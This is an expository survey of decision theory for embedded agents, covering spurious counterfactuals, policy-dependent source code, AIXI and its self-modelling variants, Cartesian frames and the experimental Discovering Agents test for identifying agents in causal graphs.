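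Exploration goes wrong if other parts of the environment respond to what the agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer is a good judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that results from random exploration, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent would then learn from exploring that stealing is profitable. But if it routinely stole, the interviewer would see this in its code and wouldn't hire it.

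The experiments therefore measure the effect of stealing unpredictably, but the agent has to decide whether to adopt a policy of stealing. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, exploration could teach an agent to take both boxes if the predictor failed to foresee the agent's experiments.

### Learned beliefs about logic

An agent might also learn what follows from its acts by watching how earlier decisions turned out. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen adapts an algorithm that learns to assign probabilities to logical statements. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. In his version, the traders bet on what would be true if the agent performed a particular act. The algorithm repeats this for each act, and the agent compares its options using the resulting prices.

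The algorithm scores traders only on their bets about the act the agent performed. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". If the agent keeps taking the 5, for example, a trader can bet that the 10 would pay nothing and never lose money. The agent could test that bet by exploring, but the results would mislead it in cases like the security guard's.

### Changing the code along with the act

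These remedies all try to give the agent sensible beliefs about what would happen if a fixed program returned something other than its actual output. Taylor argues that the search for such logical counterfactuals is a mistake. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then performs act X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X, as it must. To keep believing that it could have performed Y, the robot has to imagine a logically impossible world where A returns Y. Taylor objects that no one has given a good account of such worlds, and that anyone who reasons about one for long enough will derive a contradiction.

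One of her two alternatives, *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had performed Y. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, and it can choose by working out which outcomes each act implies, as Slepnev's agents do. Once it has had time to deduce its own behaviour, the implications about Y become vacuously true.

Taylor used to hold this view but now sees several problems with it. Two agents that know different amounts will disagree about which implications are informative, which makes it hard for one to judge whether the other chose well. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, although it would have committed beforehand to paying. It is still vulnerable to spurious proofs, so it probably needs the chicken rule, with that rule's difficulties.

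A critic in the comments suggests that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of implications. To avoid 0/0, the critic would follow Alan Hájek and treat the probability of o given a as basic instead of defining it as P(a and o) / P(a), so it could have a value even when P(a) is zero. The critic claims that an EDT-style agent could then escape both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. The laws of probability don't determine that value when P(a) is zero, so the agent would still need a way to arrive at a sensible one.

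Taylor's preferred alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had performed Y, its policy and therefore its code would have been different, and it would have read some other program, B, when it inspected itself. Even after proving that A performs X, the robot can consider Y without contradiction, because in the world where it performs Y, it runs B instead of A. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

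The drawback is that what the robot sees early on depends on what it does later. If it had found B, its programmers would have written B, so something in their past would also have been different. Philosophers who let the past vary with the act accept something similar for Ahmed's bets, but in the case of Taylor's robot, the past may have to differ in much more than a few microscopic details.

The same critic develops this point with a repeated choice in which going left always yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite a lifetime of evidence that left is better. The most likely worlds in which anyone would write such code may be very different from the real one. For example, this kind of choice might be rare in those worlds, and going right might usually yield 100. The agent would then go right because of what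 that choice yields in a world that has little to do with its own.

The critic then imagines a series of programs. The Nth program goes right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Otherwise it goes left. Suppose a tenth of these programs are in worlds with unusually high rewards. Then at least one program up to about N = 10 is probably in such a world. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to about 10%, it can imagine being that program, and it goes right again. It might therefore never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The critic acknowledges that this argument is loose, since Taylor hasn't specified a full decision procedure.

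Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are even stranger. They require the agent to suppose that a program which always maximises its payoff goes right, and that going right maximises its payoff. She finds it more natural to infer that a program that goes right isn't a pure maximiser, or is maximising something else. She compares this to the smoking lesion problem, and expects her approach to have much in common with EDT, because both treat an act as evidence of what kind of agent performed it. This makes the critic's worry more serious, since such evidence sometimes shouldn't affect the choice. Taylor says her theory isn't yet worked out, and claims only that it is more promising than a theory of contradictory worlds.

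Another commenter would handle contradictions as Pearl does, by removing facts before adding new ones. To work out what would have happened if a vase had not broken, a reasoner first deletes "the vase is broken" from what it knows, along with anything that implies it. An agent could likewise delete the facts about its own code that reveal its choice. It could often do this in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. The commenter sees this as freedom for the designer, but in Newcomb's problem the designer would have to decide whether to delete the predictor's forecast as well, and that decision determines how many boxes the agent takes.

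### Deciding as finding out

*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) makes the more radical proposal that an agent changes nothing by deciding and only discovers which possible world it lives in. To analyse a problem, we list the possible worlds, work out the probability and utility of each, and see which kind of agent does best. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has two possible worlds, one in which the agent takes one box and is rich, and one in which it takes both and is not. We don't have to imagine anything impossible, because no possible world contains a rich two-boxer.

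In the case of the householder and the termite letter, the method favours refusing to pay, as updateless EDT does. According to the post, it also has an advantage over theories whose users an unfair predictor can single out for punishment. If one predictor pays only agents that use a certain theory and another pays only agents that reject it, the list of possible agents includes one that uses the theory with the first predictor and rejects it with the second.

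One reader objects that people, cats and driverless cars all steer towards what they want, and that this is what "deciding" ordinarily means. The post's treatment of causes raises a more practical difficulty. According to the post, only the correlation matters in the smoking lesion problem as stated, and the direction of causation would matter only if someone could change the correlation, for example by curing the lesion. But the hospital's records supported opposite choices depending on whether severity affected treatment or treatment affected severity. Someone who lists possible worlds for a new patient has to decide which of these happened to get the probabilities right.

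In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's list of possible worlds seems to have two entries: one where it takes the 5 and has 5 dollars, and one where it takes the 10 and has 10. We can write both down because we don't know which program is making the choice. An agent that has proved it takes the 5 has only one consistent world left on its list, so it has nothing to compare that world with.

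## AIXI: Turing-machine environments with fixed input and output channels

AIXI, the idealised learner on which the character Alexei is based, never faces the five-and-ten problem, because it cannot deduce from its model of the world what it will do. It represents its environment as a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules and can carry out any computation that a program can. The agent's action is a symbol that the machine reads.

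Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the interaction as a series of cycles. In cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward r_k, which is a number. This continues until the last cycle, m. AIXI chooses its action by the formula

```
a_k = arg max     Σ    ...  max     Σ    [r_k + ... + r_m]  Σ 2^(-ℓ(q))
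          a_k  o_k,r_k      a_m  o_m,r_m                    q
```

where the lower line shows what each operation runs over. It is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program for U, a *universal* Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program. Given q and all the actions from a_1 to a_m, U prints a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum covers only the programs that print the sequence under consideration, including everything the agent has already received. A program that would have printed something else drops out, which is how AIXI learns.
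- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
- r_k + ... + r_m is the reward still to come.
- Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment might send back in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one cycle before it acts in the next.

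### Two programs and two buttons

Suppose the agent's lifetime is two cycles, it presses a red or a blue button in each, and only two programs are possible.

- Program 1 is 2 bits long. Red always pays 1, blue always pays 0, and a light stays off.
- Program 2 is 3 bits long. It does the same until the agent presses blue. That first press pays 0 but switches the light on, and from then on blue pays 5.

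The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 once we rescale them to sum to one. If the agent presses red first, it gets 1 under either program and learns nothing, so it presses red again for a total of 2. If it presses blue first, it gets 0 but learns from the light which program is running. It then presses red for 1 if the light is off, or blue for 5 if the light is on. The expected total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5, or about 2.33, so AIXI presses blue first.

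Without the alternation of max and Σ, the agent would have to fix both presses in advance, and it would press red twice, because pressing blue twice has an expected total of only 1.67. AIXI would also press red first if program 2 were one bit longer, because the rescaled weights would then be 4/5 and 1/5, and pressing blue first would be worth 1.8, less than the 2 from pressing red. Program lengths depend on the language that U uses, so AIXI's early choices can also depend on that language.

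AIXI considers every program, and no computer can carry out that calculation exactly. Hutter regards it more as a definition of ideal behaviour than as an algorithm. Programmers have built approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### What the Turing machine adds to a function

A payoff table gives one outcome for each act and state. A Turing machine can remember earlier acts, as program 2 does with its light, and use them to determine its response to later ones. No one has to specify the possible states, because the agent begins with every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even if the true environment is not computable, AIXI's predictions do almost as well as those of any program on its list. But proofs that its *actions* are good assume that the true environment is on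 the list.

U still receives the actions as input, so no program has to produce them. Each program is in effect one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, extended over a lifetime, because it determines what the agent would receive under each sequence of actions. Like a causal decision theorist, AIXI doesn't treat the action it is considering as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so supposing an action doesn't change any program's weight.

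AIXI's formula is causal, but it treats anything that reaches the agent after an action as an effect of that action. In Newcomb's problem, the reward arrives after the action, so a program can compute the payment from the action. Suppose AIXI has played many times against a predictor that is never wrong, and has sometimes taken one box and sometimes both, in no simple pattern. A short program that fits this record pays 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. A program that fills the box without reading the action would have to contain the whole pattern of the agent's choices, which makes it much longer. AIXI should therefore take one box, even though a causal formula might suggest taking both.

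### Are an agent's channels real?

Demski and Garrabrant say that computing arg max f(a) tends to assume that an agent can see outcomes as a function of its actions. Their example is AIXI, which has clearly defined input and output channels.

The objector denies that this is an assumption, because an agent that affects nothing is not an agent, and the whole point of modelling the world is to learn how one's actions affect it. That seems right about what an agent needs, since every theory so far ends by scoring each option. But an agent can have influence without knowing what that influence is. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what the agent's choice influences, and the definition of an agent doesn't settle it.

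The objector adds that anyone who finds functions too simple can use AIXI's Turing machines instead. These are richer, as the two buttons show, but they still treat the action as an input, which is the point in dispute. The objector also doubts that embedding an agent changes much, and compares it to running Windows inside Linux, where a paint program works as it always did. The comparison holds only if the host computer's behavior doesn't depend on how the guest program works. It fails for a predictor, which is like a host that reads the guest's code and acts on it.

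The two sides are more evenly matched on channels. The objector argues that an agent's channels must be definite at some level. Strictly speaking, you can't lift a box, only move your arms, or perhaps only fire your motor neurons, and you have a fixed number of those, just as a processor has a fixed number of pins. The reply is that inputs and outputs aren't part of the laws of physics. A pin is an arrangement of matter like any other, and "output" is a label people find useful.

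Both can be right, because the number of pins is definite once someone has decided to count pins. It is harder to tell whether the pins are the chip's only channels. A chip also gives off heat and draws current, and cryptographers have recovered secret keys from chips by measuring the current. The objector replies that people don't plan around the heat from their own brains, which is fair for people because nobody else makes much use of that heat. Which channels matter therefore depends on what else is in the environment, which an agent can't learn by counting its pins.

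The reply also charges that AIXI cannot represent damage to its hardware, so it would let something destroy that hardware for the smallest gain in reward. This is only partly right. AIXI's formula maximizes over actions at every remaining cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing well until cycle m. It therefore can't represent an accident that makes it choose badly, but it can represent one that ends its rewards, because an environment program can output zero reward from some point on, whatever the agent does. Hutter thinks a robot controlled by AIXI would probably not take drugs, since dying from them would leave it with little long-term reward. He leaves open whether it could learn to preserve itself or would need some of that built in. It could hardly learn this by experiencing its own destruction, because it would not survive to use what it learned.

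AIXI ignores leaks, which are effects its computations have on the environment other than through its actions. The programs that model the environment take AIXI's actions as input, but not its computations, so no program can make an outcome depend on how the agent reached its decision.

The reply is also right that AIXI can't represent an exact model of itself. Its calculation is uncomputable, so no program on its list performs it. For the same reason, AIXI can't represent a second AIXI as an opponent. It can still represent rough models of itself, and in the repeated Newcomb game it responds sensibly to a predictor without representing how the predictor works. The objector thinks a computable version, AIXItl, could count itself as part of its environment. AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it has to evaluate all of them, so it needs more time than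 any one of them and isn't on its own list.

Finally, the objector compares AIXI to the ideal gas law, which engineers use although no gas obeys it exactly. Demski and Garrabrant don't mind that AIXI could never run, but they object that it achieves rationality by being much bigger than its world, and so leaves out what they want to understand.

### Inside the causal graph, one step at a time

Everitt and colleagues replace the separate agent with one that is part of a causal graph. The graph has an action and a *percept* (whatever the agent receives) for every cycle, each with arrows to all later actions and percepts. A hidden state has arrows to every action and percept. It contains facts the agent can't observe about itself, such as whether it has a certain parasite. The agent's model μ assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its percepts.

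With h for the history so far, the agent scores an action by

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, u(e) is the utility of a percept, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following its policy from there. There are three versions, which differ only in P(e):

- *Action-evidential*: μ(e | h, a), which conditions on the next action.
- *Policy-evidential*: μ(e | h, a, π), which also conditions on π, the agent's plan for all its later actions.
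- *Causal*: μ(e | h, do(a)).

A policy-causal version would add nothing, because intervening on later actions reveals nothing about the hidden state.

A variant of one of their examples shows how the evidential versions differ. Suppose half the population has a parasite that makes people fond of cats. People with the parasite pet 80% of the kittens they meet, and everyone else pets 20%. An agent has a 50% chance of meeting a kitten today and plans not to pet it. Someone with the parasite would act in line with this plan with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and anyone else with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The policy-evidential agent treats the plan as evidence straight away, so its probability of having the parasite falls from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. The action-evidential agent keeps this probability at 0.5 until it meets a kitten, and then uses 0.2 as its probability of having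 the parasite when it evaluates not petting the kitten.

Everitt and colleagues also add an earlier step to Newcomb's problem, in which the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Both kinds of evidential agent decline, since they will take one box anyway. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast, but sees no use for the contract if the box has already been filled or left empty. The fine makes one-boxing $1,000 better whatever the box contains, so the agent will take one box, and the predictor will foresee this. Against a 99% accurate predictor, a causal agent that signs before the forecast expects $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 if it doesn't sign.

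The model has to give every action a positive probability, but the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model will not match reality, as Everitt and colleagues admit. All three versions, including the causal one, also treat *past* actions as evidence about the hidden state. This is reasonable if the state influences what the agent does, but the agent also needs an accurate model of its own behaviour. The agent with the five slot machines made the same inference and was misled because its model described an expert's choices instead of its own.

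### Learning to predict oneself

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which learns a model of its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies as well as one of environments, and gives more weight to policies that have predicted its actions well. To choose an action, it considers each option for the present cycle and uses the mixture of policies to predict what it would do in all later cycles. It therefore maximises only over the present action, whereas AIXI maximises over the action in every remaining cycle.

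This difference can change what Self-AIXI does. Suppose it faces the two buttons and assigns a probability of 1/2 to pressing each one in the second cycle. Pressing red first is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Pressing blue first is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.33, because a random press earns 3 on average when the light is on. Self-AIXI presses red where AIXI would press blue, because it doesn't expect to make good use of the information from the light.

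Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's as it learns. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found gaps in the argument. The argument assumes that the agent's actual policy belongs to the set of policies in its mixture, but nobody had constructed a set for which this is true. They constructed one using reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them. A computer can approximate some of these oracles arbitrarily closely, but without knowing how close it is. The argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent values actions outside its policy, which nobody has shown to hold for any set of policies and environments.

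*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds epsilon-exploration to Self-AIXI. It proves, without the unjustified assumptions, that the resulting agent's behaviour becomes nearly optimal in the long run. The proof concerns environments that respond only to the agent's actions, so it does not cover an interviewer who reads the agent's code.

Wyeth and colleagues also noticed that one equation in the 2023 paper fails to update on the latest action. They think this is a mistake, but it would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, whereas the intended version is evidential. In the intended version, an agent that supposes it presses blue should give more weight to policies that press blue, and so change its forecast of its next press. With the equation as published, the agent learns nothing about its policy from supposing the press.

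### One model for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it can learn about itself from its actions but not about a twin in its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study *Joint AIXI*, a variant that drops this assumption. It uses a single mixture of programs, each of which predicts the entire history, including actions. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, so it follows the action-evidential rule.

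This makes some simple patterns hard to learn. For example, AIXI easily learns an environment in which the reward is 0 or 1 and always copies the action, because "copy the action" is one of the programs on its list. Joint AIXI has no such program, since each of its programs must also predict the actions. A program that predicts the actions well but the rewards badly may gain weight from its success with the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will copy the action.

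The result is limited because those sequences are uncomputable and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Joint AIXI's predicted probabilities also sum to less than one, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, but whether it can learn random environments is still unknown. Another variant judges programs only by how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. It learns whatever AIXI can learn, which is consistent with the slot machine example.

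Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and modeled the agent as a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant add that a designer outside the universe still chooses which bits to put on the tape.

### Why copies are likely

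In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also give the agent a single model of its actions and percepts. The model's hypotheses are *universes*, each describing both the agent and everything around it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this agent cooperates, as an EDT agent does.

They also explain why an agent should expect its choices to correlate with those of others. If describing one agent takes 100 bits and specifying a second copy takes 10 more, a universe with two copies needs 110 bits for its agents, while one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity needs 200. If weights halve with each bit, the universe with copies starts out 2⁹⁰ times more probable than any particular universe with unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information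 about each other.

This partly answers a question that functional decision theory left open, which is when two processes count as computing the same function. Here they are alike to the degree that one description serves for both. But the agent reasons evidentially, so it may also wrongly refuse the chewing gum, unless it has already noticed its own craving. Its mixture gives every action some probability, so it never divides by zero, but its expectations about an action it almost never takes come from universes in which it behaves oddly, as happened with the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray struck it.

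Two such agents must also predict each other. If each keeps a list of policies that the other might have, its best response to that list may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's best response, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. Game theorists call the requirement that each list include the other agent's actual policy a *grain of truth*. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a new idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that such agents come close to a state in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. These beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but may remain wrong about actions that the agents never take.

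An agent that predicts its own actions can represent a kind of damage that AIXI can't, because one of the universes it considers may contain an accident after which it acts differently. The agent still receives its history as an alternating list of actions and percepts, so someone has already decided which events in the universe are its outputs.

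## Drawing the line between agent and environment: Cartesian frames and the discovery of agents

AIXI and its relatives start from a list of the agent's outputs supplied by someone else. Two research programs do not fix that list in advance. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, lets whoever describes a situation draw the line between agent and environment in different places and compare the results. A group mostly at DeepMind tries to find the line by experiment.

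### Rows, columns and worlds

A *Cartesian frame* has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function from A × E to W that maps each pair of options to a possible world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) also uses an umbrella as its example. The agent either carries the umbrella or doesn't, and the environment provides either rain or sun.

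| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A Cartesian frame is like a payoff table with worlds as entries instead of utilities, and without probabilities. It describes the agent's options but not which one the agent should choose.

Now take any set S of worlds, such as those in which the agent has an umbrella.

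- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can *control* S if it can do both.

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because it has one in every world in the top row and in none in the bottom row. It doesn't control the rain, since each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It can ensure "umbrella or sun" by carrying the umbrella, but it can't prevent that outcome, because the bottom row contains a sunny world.

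If the agent sees the weather before it chooses, the frame gains two rows: carry the umbrella only if it rains, and carry it only if the sun shines. The agent then also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. We can treat carrying and not carrying as the basic acts and the new rows as policies built from them, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that "match" and "mismatch" could equally be the basic acts. We can also write down a frame without deciding whether an agent's output is the movement of its mouth or the words it speaks. This makes the dispute over whether output channels are always definite somewhat less pressing, although whoever lists the rows must still know what the agent can bring about.

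Suppose we add a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now includes the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella *if no meteor strikes*. We can recover its ordinary powers by deleting the meteor column. Garrabrant calls deleting columns *assuming* and deleting rows *committing*.

### Three frames for one pair of twins

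The same worlds can belong to several frames. The twin prisoner's dilemma has four worlds, one for each combination of acts, and we can divide it up in at least three ways:

- If one player is the agent and the twin is the environment, the frame has two rows and two columns, and the agent controls only its own act.
- If the pair is a team, the frame has four rows and a single column, and the team controls everything.
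- If the agent is the function that both twins compute, the frame has two rows and a single column. In one row both twins cooperate, and in the other both defect.

A CDT agent reasons as the single player, and an FDT agent reasons as the shared function. We can derive both agents' frames from the team's. To get the single player's frame, we move the twin's choice into the environment, which *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls *externalizing*. To get the function's frame, we commit the team to the two rows in which the twins act alike. In the paper's terms, each of these smaller agents is a *subagent* of the team. The paper proves that we can always get from an agent to any of its subagents by committing and then externalizing. In its example of a corporation, a personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole company but not of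 the finance department.

The frames show exactly where the disagreement about the twins lies, but they don't determine which frame the agent ought to use. We could just as easily write the team's frame for two strangers who have no way to coordinate.

We could also make the weather the agent. Every Cartesian frame has a dual, which swaps its rows and columns. In the dual of this frame, the weather chooses rain or sun and the walker is part of its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) finds the same symmetry in models that start from a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Neither formalism distinguishes an agent from its environment.

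### Every row meets every column

A frame assumes that the agent can choose any of its options whichever option the environment takes. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this free choice as fundamental. They write Newcomb's problem as a frame whose rows are the two acts and whose columns are the possible contents of the opaque box. The frame therefore includes a world where the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full, and another where it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. Neither can happen if the predictor is perfect. Committing removes a whole row and assuming removes a whole column, but excluding only these two worlds would require removing single cells from opposite corners, and the result would no longer be a frame.

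We can avoid the problem by choosing different columns. If they are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", we can delete the second when the predictor is perfect, and the agent then controls whether the box is full. If the predictor sometimes errs, we must keep both columns. The agent then controls only how many boxes it takes, as in the original frame, because each row still contains the same two worlds. To distinguish a 99% accurate predictor from one that guesses at random, we would need to add probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to later work. Adding them would revive the dispute over the two payoff tables.

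*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests reading the environment as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". On this reading, each column resembles one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and anything that varies with the agent's choice belongs in the cells. A frame can then represent any predictor, but only if whoever builds it already knows what varies with the choice, and nobody gives Emmy, the embedded agent, that information.

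One of Garrabrant's theorems bears on the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In his sense, an agent can *observe* S if, for any two of its options, it has a third that leads to the same world as the first when S holds and to the same world as the second when S doesn't. He proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose one of the agent's options guarantees S and another rules it out. If the agent could observe S, it would also have an option that leads to the same world as the second when S holds and to the same world as the first when S doesn't. Under that option, S would be false if it were true and true if it were false, which is a contradiction.

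If the agent's options are complete policies and the predictor is perfect, the agent controls whether the large box is full. It therefore can't observe this in Garrabrant's sense, even though it can see the money through the glass. Updateless agents treat the money they see in much the same way.

### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The weather is not an agent, and neither is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

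Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It chooses left or right, and it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put and the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do equally well at first but would not adapt.

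Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure on a mechanised causal graph, which has extra *mechanism nodes*. In the mouse example, these nodes represent how slippery the ice is, how the cheese is placed and the mouse's decision rule.

1. The experimenter takes each pair of nodes in turn, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, she draws an arrow.
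2. She then finds out which variables the system values for their own sake. If she makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. Nothing in the graph lies downstream of the cheese, so the mouse must want the cheese for itself. If she cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese as well, which confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice could achieve.
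3. She labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility. If several decisions and utilities have links of this kind, she assigns them all to one agent.

The mouse has to be able to notice the changes. If the experimenter alters the ice for only one run, the mouse acts on what it learned before, and the experimenter can't tell whether it would adapt. She has to alter the ice for every run, wait until the mouse has relearned, and then compare its new behaviour with the old.

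Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph if certain demanding assumptions hold. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

A thermostat alone fails this test for agency, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same holds for most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The program stops adapting once training ends and its policy is fixed, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The boundary of an agent may therefore have to include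 the process that created it.

### Actor and critic

Some reinforcement learning systems consist of a *critic*, which estimates the reward for each action, and an *actor*, which picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the critic's estimates toward the actual rewards. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. The critic learns these values and the actor goes left. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic revises its estimates and the actor goes right. But if she swaps them while holding the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes left.

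The procedure therefore finds two agents. The critic responds to changes in how actions lead to rewards, and the actor responds only to the critic. Missing one of them can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised a graph that seemed reasonable but treated only the critic as an agent. The standard analysis of that graph wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The correct graph treats both as agents, but the standard analysis can't be applied to it because it covers only single agents. A coarser graph that omits some variables has just one agent, which does try to influence its reward.

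The number of agents therefore depends on the level of detail. Roman Leventov, in a comment on the blog version of *Discovering Agents*, thinks that the actor and critic are best modelled as one agent, with the critic as part of how the actor decides. A co-author says in the same discussion that he expects *some* agency to remain when the level of detail changes, but does not expect the number of agents to stay the same.

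### What the experiment misses

If a human and a robot share exactly the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent. If a player's act doesn't affect her own payoff, the procedure doesn't identify her as an agent, even when her decision rule affects that payoff because another player responds to it. An updateless agent gets the million in a similar way, because the predictor responds to its decision rule. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

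*Discovering Agents* also advises modellers to choose variables that are *logically independent*, meaning that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. This resembles the requirement that every row of a Cartesian frame can be combined with every column. Identical twins make both requirements hard to meet, because one twin's choice rules out a different choice by the other. An experimenter who intervenes on the twins' programs finds only the physical links that CDT uses, so the procedure can't find the logical link in an FDT agent's graph.

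Leventov objects that someone has to carry out the procedure, and that it matters who does. He thinks a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it directly and everyone learns about it only from the variable it governs. He also doubts that we can always separate a slowly changing rule from the quick choices it produces, since people sometimes change their whole policy after a single event.

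Another reader of the *Discovering Agents* post asks what counts as a policy, such as whether a spinal reflex is one, and whether an ant fights because it represents a wish to save its queen. The reply is that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits it from its designers, while a "proper agent" such as a human can adapt without evolving again. On the question of who runs the experiments, the reply is that they need only be possible in principle, because their main purpose is to make informal arguments precise. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means accepting that nobody can yet use the procedure to list the agents in an arbitrary environment.

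### From the observer's graph to the agent's

The mouse can't run this test on itself, because it would have to see how it behaves after relearning under several arrangements of ice and cheese. Even if it knew that it would adapt, it still wouldn't know which way to go under the present arrangement. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues but also lists an *outcome model* among an agent's capacities, meaning that the agent can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This is closer to what the mouse needs in order to choose.

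Another definition could start from the agent's side and count anything that can perform do-operations on a causal graph as an agent. This seems to exclude embedded agents, because an intervention comes from outside the graph, so whatever intervenes can't also be one of the nodes. In the comments on *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, one person claims that no practical decision theory puts the agent inside the graph in the way the post does. Someone replies by asking what EDT would be if the agent weren't part of its model of the world.

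Mechanism nodes offer a way to put the agent in the graph, because the mouse's act and its decision rule are separate nodes. Intervening on the act doesn't remove the causes of the rule, which include the ice and the cheese. The graph can therefore show an agent that responds to reasons and whose acts someone else can intervene on.

This fully answers the objection for an observer outside the graph, but only partly for an agent using the graph to make its own decision. The arrows into the agent's rule imply that it will adopt whichever rule is best, but the agent still has to work out which rule that is. To do so, it has to cut an arrow that an observer would keep, either from its rule to its act, as under CDT, or into the rule itself, as under updateless CDT.

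### Who draws the first line?

The experiments can begin only after someone has chosen the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which ones are included. If the modeller leaves out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the decision. If she leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the position as what the mouse wants.

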